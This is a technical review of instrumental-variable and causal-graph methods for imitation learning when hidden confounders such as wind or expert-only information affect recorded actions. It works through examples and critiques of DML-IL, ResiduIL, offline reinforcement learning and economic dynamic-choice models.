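Statisticians can correct for an instrument's memory by holding part of the past fixed. Thams, Søndergaard and colleagues (2022) show how to do this in *Identifying Causal Effects using Instrumental Time Series*, where the instrument is a time series. They want to find the effect β of an input X(t−1) on the next output Y(t) when a hidden series disturbs both. The instrument, I, affects the input but is independent of the hidden series.

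The obvious choice, using I(t−2) as the instrument for X(t−1), fails even though the instrument series has nothing to do with the confounder. I(t−2) resembles I(t−3), which affected the earlier input X(t−2), then the earlier output Y(t−1), and through it the current output. Thams and colleagues prove that for single-valued series the estimate tends to

β / (1 − product of the two memories),

where the memories are the fractions of their previous values that the instrument and the output retain. If both are 0.5, the estimate is a third too high. If both are 0.9, it is more than five times too high.

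Their first repair holds I(t−3) fixed. The learner removes whatever I(t−3) predicts from the instrument, the input and the output, then applies the usual method to what remains. The instrument is then only the part of I(t−2) that was new at that step, which can affect the output only through X(t−1). Holding the past input and output fixed instead would not work, because the instrument and the hidden series both affect the past input and so become correlated among cases where it is the same.

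The second repair adds the previous output Y(t−1) as an input and uses several lags of the instrument series to estimate both effects at once. One instrument series can serve several inputs if it influences them differently enough. If two inputs have exactly the same memory, their effects cannot be separated, and in simulations of this case the error did not fall as the data grew. Distant lags were also a poor substitute for additional instruments. Across 1,000 randomly drawn systems, two lags from each of three instrument series usually gave a smaller error than six lags of a single series.

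In imitation, the past states would have to serve as the instrument series, but they fail its main requirement, independence from the hidden series, because the wind moves the craft. Applying the first repair literally makes the estimate worse. With ρ = 0.8, using s(t−1) as the instrument while holding s(t−2) fixed gives a slope of −0.01, further from −0.5 than cloning's −0.07. This happens because the part of s(t−1) that s(t−2) does not predict is mostly wind.

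Holding both the previous state and the previous action fixed looks more promising, since together they determine the previous disturbance:

n(t−1) = a(t−1) + 0.5 s(t−1).

Among moments with the same s(t−1) and a(t−1), the only uncertain part of the current disturbance is the fresh shock e(t), which has not yet touched the state. The confounding is gone. But in the running example s(t) is exactly s(t−1) + a(t−1), so moments with the same previous state and action also have the same current state. Nothing is left to compare. The regression can only return weights on two of the three quantities, for instance

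a(t) ≈ −0.1 s(t) + 0.4 a(t−1),

and both experts of the last example produce these weights. Thams and colleagues mention a search method that Fair published in 1970 for errors that persist in this way. A search over ρ would find two values that fit the recordings equally well, 0.8 and 0.5.

The repair works if the dynamics have shocks of their own. Suppose that at each step something other than the wind in the recorded action, such as a brief downdraught, also displaces the craft by a random amount w(t):

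s(t) = s(t−1) + a(t−1) + w(t).

With the previous state and action held fixed, the current state varies only because of w(t). The expert cancels half of that displacement, so the regression recovers −0.5. This holds for autoregressive noise with any ρ and for gusts of any length, so the regression does not require knowing the horizon.

Precision depends on the size of these shocks. With ρ = 0.8 and 100 flights, the standard error is about 0.17 if the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 0.85 if it is 0.1. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 1,200 flights in the first case and 29,000 in the second. The shocks also have to be independent of the wind, which is doubtful when both come from the same weather. The log of positions has to be accurate too, because an error in it looks like a shock that the expert did not respond to, which flattens the slope.

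The published tests offer few of the shocks this method needs. In the test with the brick on the frozen lake, the only shocks come from the noise in the push. In LunarLander, the simulator's own random disturbance might have supplied others, but Swamy and colleagues switched it off.

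## When the expert also knew something the learner cannot see: 2024 to 2026

The methods described so far assume that the expert reacts only to what the recordings contain. *A Unifying Framework for Causal Imitation Learning with Hidden Confounders* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) allows for recordings that lack both a lasting disturbance and some of the information the expert acted on. (It is the preprint of their 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations paper, which introduced the noise horizon.) The method again uses the past as an instrument, but the learned policy also takes the past as an input, which makes it hard to say which policy the method finds.

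### Two kinds of hidden variable

Their main example is a program that has to learn airline pricing from records of destinations, flight times, earlier sales and prices. The airline's experts, who set the profit margin, know about seasonal demand and coming events that nobody logged. The recorded price also includes operating costs such as fuel and maintenance, which the experts do not know when they set the margin. Seasonal demand is therefore an expert-only variable, and operating cost is noise hidden from both expert and learner. In their conference talk, Shao and colleagues give the example of a drone whose pilot has a map of no-fly zones but cannot foresee the wind. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a causal graph to make the same distinction.

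The learner should remove the wind's effect from the actions it copies. But the pilot turned away from the no-fly zone on purpose, so the learner should do the same if it can work out where the zone is. Before 2025, researchers mostly studied these two problems separately, as Swamy and colleagues did in their two 2022 papers.

We can include both with a small change to the running example. Suppose the pilot wants to follow a line at g, which is 2 on half of the flights and −2 on the rest, and only the pilot knows which. The pilot intends −0.5 (s(t) − g), and the wind is as before. The position now has a variance of 8, with 4 from wandering around the line and 4 from variation in g. Fitting a straight line to the recorded positions and actions gives a slope of −1 / 8, or −0.125. Using s(t−1) as the instrument gives −1.5 / 7, or −0.21. The instrument fails because g affects both the previous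 position and the action.

No rule based on the current position alone would do well here, because at position 0 the pilot intends +1 on some flights and −1 on others. But a learner that remembers the flight can soon tell whether the line is at 2 or −2, since the average position over 100 steps is typically within about 0.4 of g.

### The moment condition for histories

Write o(t) for the expert-only variable, n(t) for the noise, and h(t) for the history, meaning all states and actions up to and including s(t). Shao and colleagues assume that noise adds to the intended action:

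a(t) = π_E(s(t), o(t)) + n(t).

They also assume a noise horizon of k steps. The noise must be additive in its effect on the action, but it may affect the state in any way. They consider the additive assumption reasonable for wind and for sums of money, but perhaps too simple for healthcare.

Their case for a finite horizon in the airline example is less convincing. They argue that last month's operating costs eventually become known, which makes them independent of current costs. But a fuel price still resembles next month's after it is published. The argument works if the experts use the published price when they set the next margin, because then only the unforeseen change remains as noise, and a good forecaster's errors are close to independent.

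Since the learner never sees o(t), it cannot recover π_E itself. The best it can do, in terms of squared error, is the average intended action given the history:

π(h(t)) = E[π_E(s(t), o(t)) | h(t)].

In the example this is −0.5 times the distance from the line's expected position. Cloning with the whole history as input gives

E[a(t) | h(t)] = π(h(t)) + E[n(t) | h(t)],

and, as before, the last term is not zero. Now average both sides over all the ways in which a flight could have continued from its history k steps ago, h(t−k). That early history is independent of the current noise, so the noise term averages zero, which leaves

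E[a(t) − π(h(t)) | h(t−k)] = 0.

This is the moment condition of the earlier sections, with h(t−k) as the instrument and the whole history h(t) as the input.

### Too many policies satisfy it

The target policy meets this condition, but so do many others. Because the history h(t) contains the instrument h(t−k), a policy can output the forecast E[a(t) | h(t−k)] without using the last k steps. Its errors average zero at every value of the instrument, by the definition of a conditional average. More generally, adding any function of the full history, minus that function's average given h(t−k), to the target policy produces another policy that meets the condition. Completeness, which Newey and Powell need for a unique solution, therefore fails whenever the policy can be any function of the history.

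The original running example, with the line at zero, shows how different these solutions can be. There s(t−1) is a valid instrument. Let the policy be p s(t) + q s(t−1). When the previous state was z, the current state averages 0.75 z and the action averages −0.375 z, so the condition requires only that

0.75 p + q = −0.375.

Every pair of weights on this line has a projected error of zero. The table shows four of these pairs, with the plain clone for comparison.

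| Policy | Projected error | Variance of the state in flight |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 s(t), the expert's rule | 0 | 4 |
| −0.25 s(t) − 0.19 s(t−1) | 0 | 5.6 |
| −0.375 s(t−1), the forecast | 0 | 8.5 |
| −s(t) + 0.375 s(t−1) | 0 | 2.3 |
| −0.25 s(t), the clone | 0.375 | 8 |

The forecast flies slightly worse than the clone. It is also further from the expert's intended actions, with a root mean square error of 0.66 against 0.5. (The fourth policy keeps closer to the line than the expert does, which is luck, since nothing in the condition favours it.)

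Shao and colleagues check that h(t−k) is independent of the noise, that it predicts h(t), and that it affects the action only through the current state and the hidden variables. Those checks establish that the instrument is valid, but a unique solution also requires a restriction on the policy. ResiduIL restricts the policy's input to s(t). In an earlier section, the learner also had the previous action, and the instruments s(t−1) and s(t−2) still recovered the right weights because s(t−2) was not an input to the policy.

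A similar restriction works when the pilot alone knows the line. Suppose the learner takes the average of a long stretch of earlier positions as its estimate of g, and limits the policy to p s(t) + q g. When the previous position was d away from the line, the current position averages g + 0.75 d and the action averages −0.375 d. The condition becomes

p (g + 0.75 d) + q g = −0.375 d,

and it holds for every g and d only if p = −0.5 and q = 0.5, which is the pilot's rule. It works because the policy sees the long average but not s(t−1).

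The restriction has to be true, though. It was true here because s(t−1) adds almost no information about g beyond the long average. If the expert-only variable changes from step to step, every past state may help to infer it, and leaving any of them out of the policy excludes the target. An engineer then has to decide which past states the policy should use and which should serve only as instruments.

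### Double machine learning

To solve the condition, Shao and colleagues adapt DML-IV, a method from *Learning Decision Policies with Instrumental Variables through Double Machine Learning* (Shao, Soleymani and colleagues, 2024). Like the related DeepIV, it works in two stages. Double machine learning is a method that Chernozhukov and colleagues published in 2018 for estimates whose first stage is a flexible model such as a neural network. It has separate remedies for two sources of systematic error in such models. Training penalises complicated functions, which flattens the predictions, and the model also memorises part of its data.

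Cross-fitting deals with the memorising. The learner divides the data into K parts, or folds. For each fold, it trains a first-stage model on all the other folds and uses that model only on the fold left out. If a first-stage model memorised every flight and was then used on those same flights, it would predict the recorded states, gusts included, and the second stage would reproduce the clone. Its predictions for a flight left out of training cannot include that flight's gusts.

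The remedy for the remaining errors is an estimating equation that small first-stage errors barely affect, a property called Neyman orthogonality. A small first-stage error e should change the equation by only about e². In the running example, suppose the first stage predicts the state as w s(t−1), where the correct w is 0.75. Regressing the action on the predicted state gives a slope of −0.375 / w. The slope is −0.469 with w = 0.8 and −0.484 with w = 0.775, compared with the correct −0.5, so halving the first-stage error only halves the final one. An orthogonal alternative keeps the recorded state as the input and uses the prediction as its instrument. The estimate is then (−1.5 w) / (3 w), which is −0.5 for any nonzero w.

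DML-IV uses neither of these equations directly. Its first stage learns two things at each instrument value z: the average output, A(z), and the distribution of the input, from which it computes the average G(z) of the function being fitted. The second stage minimises the average of

(A(z) − G(z))².

DeepIV compares G(z) with the individual outputs instead. In 2024 Shao and colleagues proved that their loss is orthogonal. Because A and G are equal at the true function, first-stage errors enter the loss only through their squares. They then showed that the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N records, assuming that the function has a fixed number of parameters and that the first-stage errors shrink faster than N^(−1/4). *Double Machine Learning for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (Shao, Soleymani and colleagues, 2025) extended the method and the rate from instruments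 to moment conditions in general.

The orthogonality proof is about the loss's value at the true function, but the estimate depends on where the loss is smallest. In the running example, A(z) is −0.375 z and G(z) is −b w z for a policy −b s, so the minimum is at b = 0.375 / w. This is the first of the two estimates above, which passes on first-stage errors in full. Replacing individual outputs with their average does not change this, because with a correct A the two losses have the same minimum, as in DeepIV. The 2024 formula for the variance of the estimate also requires inverting the slope of the average loss at the true parameters, but that slope is zero because the loss has its minimum there. The printed argument therefore does not establish the 1/√N rate, although the estimate can still converge that fast when the first stage does.

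Even so, DML-IV had lower errors than DeepIV, DeepGMM, Kernel IV and DFIV on a simulated benchmark of demand for airline tickets, with 20 runs per method. A version that skips cross-fitting to save computation did equally well when the inputs were a few numbers, but did worse when they included images, where memorising is a greater danger.

### DML-IL and its printed loss

The version for imitation is called DML-IL. With cross-fitting, it works as follows.

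1. Divide the recorded flights into K folds. For each fold, train a roll-out model on the other folds. From the history up to step t−k, this model predicts a joint distribution of the states that follow and the action at step t.
2. For each recorded history h(t−k), use the model that has not seen that flight to generate a simulated history up to step t and a simulated action.
3. Adjust the policy, a neural network, to reduce the squared gap between the simulated action and the policy's output for the simulated history.

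Dividing by whole flights is sensible because neighbouring steps of one flight share gusts.

In its last step, DML-IL as printed squares the difference for each draw, whereas DML-IV averages the function over many draws before taking the difference and squaring it. Shao's thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, prints the DML-IL step the same way. What this loss recovers depends on how the simulated history and action are related.

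If the model draws a(t) and h(t) jointly, as the notation suggests, a good model produces pairs with the same distribution as the recorded ones. Regressing a(t) on h(t) then gives E[a(t) | h(t)], which is the ordinary clone with history, so the instrument has no effect.

If the draws are independent given h(t−k), the simulated states of the last k steps add no information about the simulated action, so the best prediction of the action is the forecast E[a(t) | h(t−k)]. This is the same single-draw problem as in DeepIV and DoubIL. The loss penalises policies whose output varies with the last k steps, and the forecast is the only policy satisfying the moment condition whose output does not.

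The table gives the results for the running example with s(t−1) as the instrument.

| Second-stage loss | Policy sees s(t) | Policy sees s(t) and s(t−1) |
|---|---|---|
| One joint draw | −0.25 s(t) | 0.07 s(t) − 0.43 s(t−1) |
| One draw of each, independent | −0.28 s(t) | −0.375 s(t−1) |
| Policy averaged before squaring | −0.5 s(t) | Not determined |

So correcting the loss is necessary, but it isn't enough for a policy that sees the instrument.

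Which row describes the experiments is uncertain. In the published network sizes, the policy receives the last k + 3 states and the roll-out model receives the oldest three of them, so the policy's input includes the whole instrument. The roll-out model's listed output is k states and no action. If the program paired those simulated states with recorded actions, the draws were independent, and the trained policy should approach the forecast. The results rule out joint draws, because DML-IL did far better than cloning with history.

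One of the paper's own explanations also fits the forecast. DML-IL's results got worse as the horizon grew, and Shao and colleagues attribute this partly to how little a history from 20 steps ago reveals about the expert-only variable. Their target policy would not have that difficulty, since it also uses the latest 20 states. However, it seems unlikely that a simulated robot could run well on states that are ten steps old, and DML-IL earned a good reward on one with a horizon of ten. This may be because the program does average over draws, or because training stops short of the minimum. A simple experiment would help settle the question by regressing a(t) directly on h(t−k), without a second stage, and checking whether the resulting policy does as well as DML-IL.

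### The bound on lost reward

Shao and colleagues extend Theorem 5.1 of the 2022 paper to expert-only variables. For a learned policy π with projected error ε,

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ T² (c ε ν + 2δ).

Here ν is the ill-posedness (κ in the earlier sections), and T and c are defined as before. The new quantity δ is the total variation distance between the expert-only variable and its expected value given the history, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under their two distributions. If the history reveals the variable completely, δ is zero and the bound reduces to the 2022 bound.

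The proof compares future reward under the true value of the expert-only variable with future reward under its expected value. Replacing one with the other introduces an error of at most Tδ at each step, and the proof does this twice. The rest of the proof is the 2022 argument about small differences in action.

The non-uniqueness affects the bound through ν, the largest ratio of true policy error to projected error. The forecast has zero projected error but positive true error, so if the policy class contains it, ν is infinite and the bound is vacuous. The target policy causes the same problem unless the history determines what the expert intended, because the paper measures true error against π_E, which depends on o(t). Measuring ν against the target instead would fix this but add another term for the part of the expert's intention that the history cannot predict.

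The distance δ can also reach its maximum when the learner is almost certain of the right value. Suppose the pilot's line is at 2 or −2, and the learner is 99.9 per cent sure that it is at 2. The expected value is then 1.996. A variable that always equals 2 or −2 has a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, from one that never does. The bound is then at least 2T², although with rewards between −1 and 1 no policy can lose more than 2T. A distance that reflected how close 1.996 is to 2 would describe the learner's situation better.

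A corollary for recordings without noise gives T² (2ε / √d + 2δ), where d is the number of components of an action. Its proof takes the total variation distance between two fixed actions to be half the sum of the differences between their components. That formula is right for lists of probabilities, but the total variation distance between two different fixed actions is 1, however close they are.

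### Experiments with both kinds of hidden variable

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on a simulated version of the airline example and on three simulated robots, Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They gave each learner 40 recordings of 500 steps each, and varied the noise horizon from 1 to 20 steps while keeping the size of the noise constant. They scaled the rewards so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert without noise scores 1.

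In the airline simulation, the expert-only variable is a moving average of about 30 random draws. The noise affects both the recorded profit and the price, but its effect on the price is ten times as strong. The noise in the price has a standard deviation of 1, which equals the largest action the expert can intend. In the published equations, the price has no effect on later profits, so a learner's mistakes cannot build up over time as they do in flight.

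The robots have to run at a target speed that changes during the run and that only the expert sees. To give the learner a chance to infer it, the researchers divided each recorded change in position by the target speed, so the rate at which the recorded position changes depends partly on the target. A few recent states may be enough to infer the target. If so, a policy limited to those states would lose little, and the older states could serve purely as instruments.

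They compared DML-IL with three other learners:

- behavioural cloning from the current state;
- BC-SEQ, which clones from the history and comes from Swamy and colleagues' work on expert-only information;
- ResiduIL with h(t−k) as its instrument and a policy that sees only the current state.

DML-IL had the highest reward and the smallest action error on all four tasks. Both forms of cloning earned little more than a random policy in the airline simulation and learned nothing useful on the robots. Including the history did not help BC-SEQ, because the recent past also helps to predict the noise. ResiduIL performed between the cloning methods and DML-IL because, as Shao and colleagues explain, its policy has no information about the expert-only variable. Its instrument is also invalid here, as in the example with the hidden line, because a variable that changes over about 30 steps links the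 past states to the current action. At a horizon of 20 in the airline simulation, DML-IL's advantage over ResiduIL nearly disappeared.

Each rival lacks something that the tasks require, so these comparisons show that a learner has to deal with both hidden variables, but not that DML-IL is the best way to do so. Tests of other solvers for the same moment condition are better evidence of how good DML-IL is. In the airline simulation, DFIV did well, better than ResiduIL, but DeepGMM did not. On Ant, both DFIV and DeepGMM failed, with errors only slightly below those of cloning. Shao and colleagues conclude that the results can depend on the solver and its settings. They blame the large number of state variables as well as the unstable training mentioned earlier. Non-uniqueness is another possible cause, because solvers can all reach a projected error near zero and still learn very different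 policies.

### Assuming the wrong horizon

DML-IL needs the noise horizon as an input, which Shao and colleagues call its main limitation. To test the effect of underestimating the horizon, they set its true value to 10 and gave the learner a smaller one. The noise is the average of the last ten draws, so its correlation with its value j steps earlier is 1 − j/10.

| Assumed horizon | Correlation of the noise over that distance | Reward, HalfCheetah | Reward, ticket pricing |
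|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

In ticket pricing the reward falls steadily, as expected when the correlation between instrument and noise grows steadily. On HalfCheetah the reward hardly changes as the assumed horizon decreases to 6, and then it halves. The correlation rises only from 0.4 to 0.5 at that point, so the sudden drop probably has to do with the robot, which may keep running under a somewhat wrong policy until its gait breaks down. The standard deviations on HalfCheetah are between 0.12 and 0.31, so the small differences among the first five rows mean little, but the drop is larger than that variation.

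The bias from a mildly invalid instrument depends on the instrument's strength, as the formula for the ratio estimator shows, although Shao and colleagues suggest that the bias is usually small. An engineer who guessed 6 instead of 10 would have lost almost none of the reward on HalfCheetah, but more than a third of it in ticket pricing.

The experiment may also have changed the policy's memory along with the instrument. In the main tests, the memory was three states longer than the horizon. If it followed the assumed horizon here too, a learner given a horizon of 5 saw 8 past and present states instead of 13, and had less information from which to infer the target speed. Keeping the memory at 13 states would separate the effect of the instrument from that of the memory.

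All the wrong values in this test were too small. A run with assumed horizons of 11 to 20 would show how much performance is lost by choosing a safe upper limit instead.

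## Outside shocks, proxy measurements and causal graphs: other routes up to 2026

A past state is a poor instrument when the wind never quite dies out, and an invalid one when the expert acts on lasting information that nobody recorded. Both problems arise because the past state and the hidden cause come from the same flight. Other methods add outside information: a recorded shock, a rough measurement of the hidden cause, or prior knowledge of which variables affect which.

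### A recorded tug

Suppose an engineer ties a line to the craft and, just before each step, tugs it sideways by a random distance w(t), which the logger stores. The motion becomes

s(t) = s(t−1) + a(t−1) + w(t).

The pilot's intended action is still −0.5 s(t). The wind is autoregressive with ρ = 0.8 and variance 2, as in the case where even distant past states gave a slope of −0.2. The tugs have variance 1.

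The tug meets the three conditions for an instrument. It moves the craft, and its covariance with s(t) is 1. The engineer draws it at random, so it is independent of the wind. The pilot reacts only to position, so the tug affects the action only through s(t). The tug's covariance with the action is −0.5, and dividing this by its covariance with s(t) gives −0.5, the pilot's rule. On the same recordings, cloning gives −0.15, and using the previous state as the instrument gives −0.17.

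The tug also distinguishes the two experts whose recordings were identical. After a tug of 1, the first moves back by 0.5 on average and the second by 0.2, regardless of the wind.

With one step from each of 100 flights, the standard error is about 0.14. Also controlling for the previous state and action removes the predictable part of the wind and lowers the standard error to about 0.08. Tugs with a standard deviation of 0.1 would be nearly useless, because the standard error would be 1.4 without this adjustment.

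The method in an earlier section inferred shocks of this kind from the logged positions instead of recording them, so errors in the log biased the estimated slope toward zero. Recording the tug avoids this bias because the log's errors are uncorrelated with the tug and leave both covariances unchanged.

The conditions can still fail if the pilot feels the jolt and reacts to it. If the pilot adds −0.2 w(t) to the intended action, the ratio becomes −0.7. Using the jolt from one step earlier restores −0.5, provided the pilot reacts to a jolt only when it happens, but the standard error rises to 0.48. Natural shocks are riskier than deliberate ones. If w(t) is a downdraught whose covariance with the wind's fresh shock is 0.2, the ratio is −0.3.

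Codevilla and colleagues deliberately disturbed the steering in their simulated driving demonstrations, so such shocks are practical at least in simulation. Swamy, Shao, Zeng and their colleagues all took their instruments from earlier time steps instead.

### Instruments that move the action

Outside instruments are more common in research on a related problem, offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from logged decisions which decisions would have been better. In that setting the action is the input and its consequence is the output, so the instrument has to affect the action.

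Liao, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use newborn care as their main example. Mothers and doctors choose between hospitals with more and less advanced intensive care, partly for reasons missing from the records. If riskier pregnancies go to the advanced hospitals, those hospitals can look worse than they are. The instrument is the difference in travel time to the nearest hospital of each kind. It affects where a mother delivers but should not otherwise affect the baby's health.

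In their model, the logged action a depends on the state x, the instrument z and a hidden influence e. The next state is x′ = F(x, a) + e, where e is fresh at every step. Because z is independent of e,

E[x′ − F(x, a) | z] = 0.

They estimate F with a game between two functions, much like AGMM. Because the reward is known, they can then compute the best policy by value iteration, working backwards from the last step. The number of records their guarantee requires grows with the fourth power of the number of steps and the inverse fourth power of the instrument's strength, so an instrument half as strong requires 16 times as many records.

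As printed, the condition leaves part of F undetermined. In the model, z is independent of the current state, so the condition still holds if any zero-mean function of the state is added to F. For example, if the true F is x + a and states average zero, then 0.2 x + a also satisfies the condition. The guarantee rules out such functions by assuming that the instrument has some strength for every function considered. A simpler fix is to condition on the current state as well as on z, which the model allows because e is drawn fresh at each step.

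Liao and colleagues also consider a hidden influence that stays constant throughout a record. They suggest removing it by subtracting each state from the next, as Anderson and Hsiao did with the permanent traits of firms.

The fourth chapter of *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* covers single decisions, using a double machine learning estimator like DML-IV. Shao borrows the example from *Deep IV* of estimating how ticket prices affect sales, with fuel cost as the instrument. Prices and sales both surge during holidays, so a naive estimate would wrongly show that higher prices increase sales.

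Suppose, with invented figures, that costly fuel raises the ticket price by 8 and lowers sales by 16 seats. Each unit increase in price then lowers sales by 2 seats. If sales would be 100 at a price of zero, revenue peaks at a price of 25. An imitator would charge what the airline's experts charged, whether or not that was near 25.

Fuel is therefore an instrument for estimating the effect of price on sales, but it is part of the noise when the goal is to learn the profit margin the experts intended, as in the pricing task for DML-IL.

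### From a policy to the costs behind it

Economists often want to know why people act as they do, so that they can predict behaviour under a new tax or technology. They treat the policy people follow as optimal and look for the costs that would make it so.

In the running example, suppose the pilot treats the wind as unpredictable and minimises squared distance plus r times squared action, summed over a long flight. Cancelling half the distance is then optimal if r = 2, and cancelling a quarter is optimal if r = 12. Because of confounding, an analyst who started from the cloned policy would infer r = 12 instead of r = 2, and so overestimate the pilot's dislike of steering by a factor of six.

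Even the correct policy does not fully determine the pilot's costs. Multiplying both costs by ten leaves the pilot's actions unchanged, so only their ratio can be found. The inferred ratio also depends on how much the pilot cares about the future. If each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, the same policy implies r = 1.64.

In *Linear IV regression estimators for structural dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) use instruments to estimate payoffs when people choose among a few options and some of what they respond to is missing or badly measured. Their applications include durable goods, land use and technology adoption, and they also estimate a model of New York taxi drivers' working hours.

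A simplified taxi driver shows how the method works. Each hour the driver either continues or stops for the day. Let p(t) be the share of drivers who stop at hour t, y(t) the hourly earnings and x(t) something unrecorded that affects all drivers, such as rain. Continuing pays θ y(t) − c + x(t) more than stopping. If the drivers' individual whims follow the distribution that economists usually assume (the one behind logit models), then

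ln[(1 − p(t)) / p(t)] + β ln p(t+1) = θ y(t) − c + x(t) + forecast error,

where β is the weight on the next hour and c absorbs a constant. The first term measures how attractive it was to continue. Part of that attraction was the chance to choose again an hour later, and the second term subtracts it. If few drivers stop in the next hour, being still at work was valuable, and ln p(t+1) is strongly negative. The analyst therefore does not need to model everything the drivers know or expect.

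Earnings are confounded, because rain brings more passengers and also makes driving unpleasant. An instrument z has to satisfy

E[z(t) × (left side − θ y(t) + c)] = 0.

A regulated rise in fares might qualify. If it adds 5 dollars to hourly earnings and 0.5 to the left side, θ is 0.1 per dollar.

The hidden state must be something individuals take as given, such as rain, so that the share of drivers who stop reflects a state they all share. A driver's own fatigue doesn't qualify because it depends on that driver's earlier choices. The data also determine only the difference between the payoffs of driving and stopping, so the analyst has to fix one of the two payoffs. The analyst also has to assume β and the distribution of the whims.

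Berry and Compiani (2023), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Dynamic Models*, allow for unrecorded influences that persist over time and have already affected the state. For example, a firm that has been unusually profitable for years, for unrecorded reasons, will have grown large. If large firms rarely leave the market, the reason may be their size or their hidden profitability.

When the decision is yes or no, an instrument usually gives a range of possible policies instead of a single one, as in Balke and Pearl's analysis of clinical trials. Suppose that past building costs affected how big firms became but are unrelated to the firms' hidden profitability today.

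| Share of firms | After years of cheap building | After years of dear building |
|---|---|---|
| Large, left | 10% | 2% |
| Large, stayed | 70% | 28% |
| Small, left | 16% | 42% |
| Small, stayed | 4% | 28% |

Let L be the share of all firms that would leave if they were large, and S the share that would leave if they were small. In causal notation, these are the chances of leaving given do(large) and do(small). Assume any firm that would leave if large would also leave if small. The instrument is independent of hidden profitability, so L and S are the same in both columns, and each column can narrow the range.

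L is at least 10 per cent, because 10 per cent of firms were large and left after the cheap years. It is at most 26 per cent, because any firm that would leave if large would also leave if small, and only 26 per cent left after those years. Similarly, S is at least 44 per cent, the total that left after the dear years, and at most 72 per cent, because 28 per cent were small and stayed. Being small therefore raises the chance of leaving by 18 to 62 percentage points. With equal numbers of firms in the two columns, the raw difference is 54 points, which is within this range but could be three times the true effect.

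Berry and Compiani apply restrictions of this kind to whole policy functions. They then find the costs that would make each remaining policy optimal. Since several policies remain, the result is a set of possible costs, which more data need not shrink to a point.

### Choosing safe inputs from a causal graph

A learner that only has to perform as well as the expert may need neither an instrument nor the expert's costs. In 2020 Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim gave a graphical test for when a learner can match the expert without them, and in 2021 they extended it to sequences of actions. The test requires a causal graph, a diagram of the recorded and unrecorded variables with an arrow from each one to those it directly affects.

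The test for one action uses the causal graph with the arrows out of that action removed. A set of recorded inputs is safe if, with those inputs held fixed, no remaining path transmits a statistical association between the action and the reward. The learner then copies the distribution of the expert's actions given the safe inputs. In a sequence, the test is applied to each action in turn, with the later actions treated as already chosen by the learner. Bareinboim and colleagues call the condition complete for imitation by cloning, and also present methods that can beat the expert if something is known about the form of the reward.

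*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, by Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (July 2026), includes a small example in which one input is unsafe. A robot reaches a junction with two routes. The exposed route succeeds only in calm weather, and the sheltered one succeeds three times in four in any weather. During the demonstrations the wind blows a quarter of the time, so both routes succeed equally often. The expert takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two times in three.

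The learner cannot see which way it is facing. It has a compass, but wind makes the needle point the wrong way. The compass helps predict the expert's choice, so a learner trained by cloning follows it. When the wind blows, this learner takes the exposed route two times in three, although that route fails in wind.

| Policy | Success when wind blows 1/4 of the time | Success when wind blows 3/4 of the time |
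|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Clone that follows the compass | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Copy of the expert's average choice, without the compass | 0.75 | 0.58 |

In the graph, wind and orientation both affect the compass, and nothing depends on the compass. Holding the compass reading fixed makes wind and orientation correlated, which links the expert's choice to the wind. Tagor and colleagues prove that giving some states more weight in training, a common remedy for covariate shift, cannot help here, because the learned rule is already the best prediction at every compass reading.

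Surprisingly, the test shows that in the running example the current position is a safe input if the reward depends on where the craft ends up. The learner may then copy the recorded actions at each position, including their scatter, which produces the clone. Without wind, the clone reproduces the expert's positions and so matches the expert's reward, but in the original wind its positions would have a variance of 12.

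The graphical test assumes that the learner controls the executed action, so the wind no longer affects it. The instrumental methods assume that the wind will keep altering whatever action the learner intends, and they try to recover the intended action.

### The maze experiments

The 2021 procedure becomes impractical over long tasks. Tagor and colleagues report that finding the safe inputs took over four hours for 2,000 steps, and that the sets of inputs grow with the length of the task. They assume that all relevant influences reach back at most k steps and that the graph looks the same at every step, which lets them solve a short version of the task and reuse the answer. The March 2026 version of *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* required only that no single arrow span more than k steps. The July version strengthens this assumption and gives a counterexample to the earlier one, in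 which a chain of short links through hidden variables carries an influence from more than k steps back.

The tests of the method used simulated robots in mazes. A four-legged robot walks through a maze in hidden wind, and the learner receives a wind-affected compass reading instead of the robot's orientation. A humanoid walks through hidden tremors, and the learner receives a vibration sensor reading instead of the body's velocity. The wind or tremors change between training and testing. The causal learners leave out the compass or vibration sensor reading.

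Two of these learners also train in the simulator. Causal SQIL rewards the policy for transitions like the expert's, and causal IQ-Learn infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

| Maze | Expert | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Cloning, safe inputs | Cloning, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 87.6 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
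| Four-legged, large | 55.9 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

Removing one misleading input raised cloning from 0 to 78 per cent on the medium maze. SQIL and IQ-Learn, which practised with all inputs, stayed between 0 and 2.4 per cent on every maze, so practice alone did not help. The two causal learners' gains over cloning with safe inputs come from practice, which is impossible with recordings alone. The last row is weak evidence, because the learners' figures there come from only 100 runs.

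The March version gives overall success rates of 91.4 per cent of the expert's for causal SQIL and 89.7 per cent for causal IQ-Learn. Each figure is the method's average success over the four mazes divided by the expert's average, so the easier mazes count the most. Averaging the ratios for the four mazes instead gives 93 and 75 per cent.

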